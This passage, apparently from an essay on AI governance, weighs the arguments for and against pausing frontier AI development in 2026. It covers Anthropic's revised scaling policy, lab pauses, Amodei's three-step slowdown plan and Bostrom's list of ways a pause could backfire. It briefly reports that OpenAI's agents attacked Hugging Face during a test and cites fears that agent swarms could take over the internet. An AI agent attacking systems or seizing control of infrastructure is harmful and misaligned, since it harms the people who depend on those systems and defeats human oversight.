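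Amodei's case also depends on his view of the danger. He accepted that misalignment is a real risk but denied that theory shows AI will inevitably, or even probably, turn against people. He said that people who don't build AI systems every day badly misjudge how easily a neat argument can turn out wrong. Häggström calls this an unfortunate mixture of "it's complicated" and an appeal to authority. He says that if Amodei has learned from years in the laboratory why the feared outcome is unlikely, he should share that reasoning with everyone. Häggström also suspects that glory and ambition influence Amodei's judgement more than money does.

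#### A pledge to pause, withdrawn

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that required it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It replaced the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

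The change follows from the argument that someone else will build advanced AI anyway. If a careful company stops while level with its rivals, a less careful one may win. But the new rule resembles the leader's behavior in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. The old pledge was also one of the clearest signs that Anthropic would act differently from its rivals under pressure. Without it, outsiders have less reason to believe that the company lowers the total risk.

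#### People who joined and people who left

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith concedes much more to the critics than Amodei does. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he estimates a double-digit percentage chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future, and says that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined anyway because he thought he could do good there by helping to shape the character and values of its models.

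His view is coherent, because someone can believe that a company shouldn't have a certain power and still try to influence how it uses that power. But his reason applies much more strongly to people who make the models safer than to people who make them more capable. A respected critic who joins also lends the company some of his reputation.

Others with similar beliefs made the opposite decision. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Jan Leike, who had co-led its work on aligning superintelligence, left the same year and said that safety had taken a back seat to products. He then joined Anthropic, so he had not rejected the idea that a careful developer helps. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, criticised the race itself, pointing out that even if one laboratory wants to be responsible,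 others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which many worried researchers had regarded as the careful developer.

### Restraint in 2026

Between January and September 2026, Amodei changed his mind about whether developers could slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title echoes the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

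He also said he had opposed a pause in 2023 because that year's models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour researchers wanted to study, so researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He compared studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

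#### One company at a time

By then, companies had begun to pause work on their own. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported, and it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

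These decisions count against the claim that competition leaves a company no choice. OpenAI stopped valuable work more than once while Anthropic was close to it or ahead. But the pauses in August lasted only weeks, and losing a few weeks does a company little harm if its rivals are months behind or have problems of their own. None of this shows that a company would stop for the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. A company that pauses alone also does little to delay the first launch by anyone else.

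#### A joint slowdown

In September Amodei proposed three steps towards a joint slowdown. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the outside evaluators at once. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the general idea but expected research to continue at the same speed, and thought companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

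Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* cites a report that Altman told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not coordinate. If he meant it, the companies may not be in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player does better by betraying even when the other cooperates. A company that would slow down if others did is held back by doubt that they will, and companies can reduce that doubt by letting others check what they do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators inside a company could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it follows its stated practices. He also warns that some forms of coordination between rivals are legally difficult without government support.

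It would be safer for the evaluators to publish what a company does about safety than how capable its unreleased systems are, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals become more reckless when they learn how close the race is. An agreement on speed would probably require some information of both kinds.

Governments were less willing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had made that interpretation easy, because he wanted China to cooperate on safety while also wanting to keep advanced chips from it.

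Häggström points out that people who say China would simply carry on often overlook that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. That is a reason to think an agreement is possible, though leaders who don't want a catastrophe may still misjudge how close they are to one. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's lead. If so, American companies could use their lead to slow down for a while and work on safety, even without an agreement.

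In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. He argues that technologies develop in the direction of money, and that regulation changes where the money is. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares. He doesn't think the industry should regulate itself.

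A slowdown that froze the companies' current positions would benefit the leading company. That is a reason for governments to set the terms, not for companies to keep racing. A developer can also have a selfish reason to propose something that would make everyone safer.

In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and control the overall pace of development. He still called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and it can be safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the United States and China had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI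 incidents. But the companies had no binding agreement to slow down.

In 1974, Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers paused these experiments until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the next year. They formed a small community, had little money at stake and knew what they wanted to settle before they resumed. AI companies are also a small community, but they have a lot of money at stake and do not know what they would want to settle during a pause, so governments would have to make up for much of this.

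The events of 2026 therefore weaken the first step of the argument without refuting it. Somebody may well build superintelligence eventually, but how soon and how carefully depends partly on what the leading companies do and ask for. A company that says others will race anyway should at least make a public, checkable promise to slow down if its competitors do too.

### How a pause could backfire

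Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might make things worse. Most of them fall into four groups:

- **The work continues out of sight.** Developers move to less careful countries, governments cheat on a treaty, or an exemption for national security shifts research to the military, where it is more secret and more destructive.
- **The danger grows during the wait.** Chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody trains large models, so AI advances in a sudden leap when the pause ends. People also remain exposed to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI might have reduced.
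- **Concern about safety loses support.** A pause comes too early and looks pointless, or warnings go unheeded and no disaster follows. Badly designed rules produce paperwork instead of safety, campaigners turn to violence, or companies close ranks against safety researchers.
- **The cure becomes a problem of its own.** Enforcing the pause requires a powerful system of control, a recession makes people more hostile to one another, or the pause never ends.

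A pause might never end even if nobody wants a permanent ban. Bostrom compares humanity to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates each time he faces the cold water. And the people in charge of a launch may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, because younger people will have replaced them by the time they are old.

He thinks the dangers depend on who does the pausing.

| Who pauses | Main attraction | Main danger |
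|---|---|---|
| The leading developer, by using up its lead | It needs no new system of enforcement and ends when a rival catches up | It may be very short, since leads amount to a few months |
| One government | It can last longer | Bureaucracy, military exemptions and an indefinite ban |
| Governments together, by treaty | It leaves fewer places where the work can continue | A permanent ban, and a global authority strong enough to become oppressive |

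Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, so the length of the list is little help in judging whether a pause would do more harm than good. Several of the dangers also exist without a pause. Governments already want AI for their armies, and companies can sideline safety researchers while they race. It is more useful to compare a particular pause with what would happen without it.

Some of the failures are also avoidable. A leap at the end of a pause is less likely if the pause covers research on algorithms as well as large training runs. Among other things, Christiano asked developers in November to stop improving their training algorithms. A pause is less likely to become a permanent ban if it has a fixed end date and extending it requires a new decision.

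Bostrom himself describes a modest pause agreement that might work if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced as they came close to building dangerous systems. Both sides would suspend large training runs for a limited time while researchers worked on the most urgent safety problems, and inspectors would visit the largest data centres to confirm that they were idle. Checking that a data centre is idle is much easier than checking that a finished superintelligence is safe.
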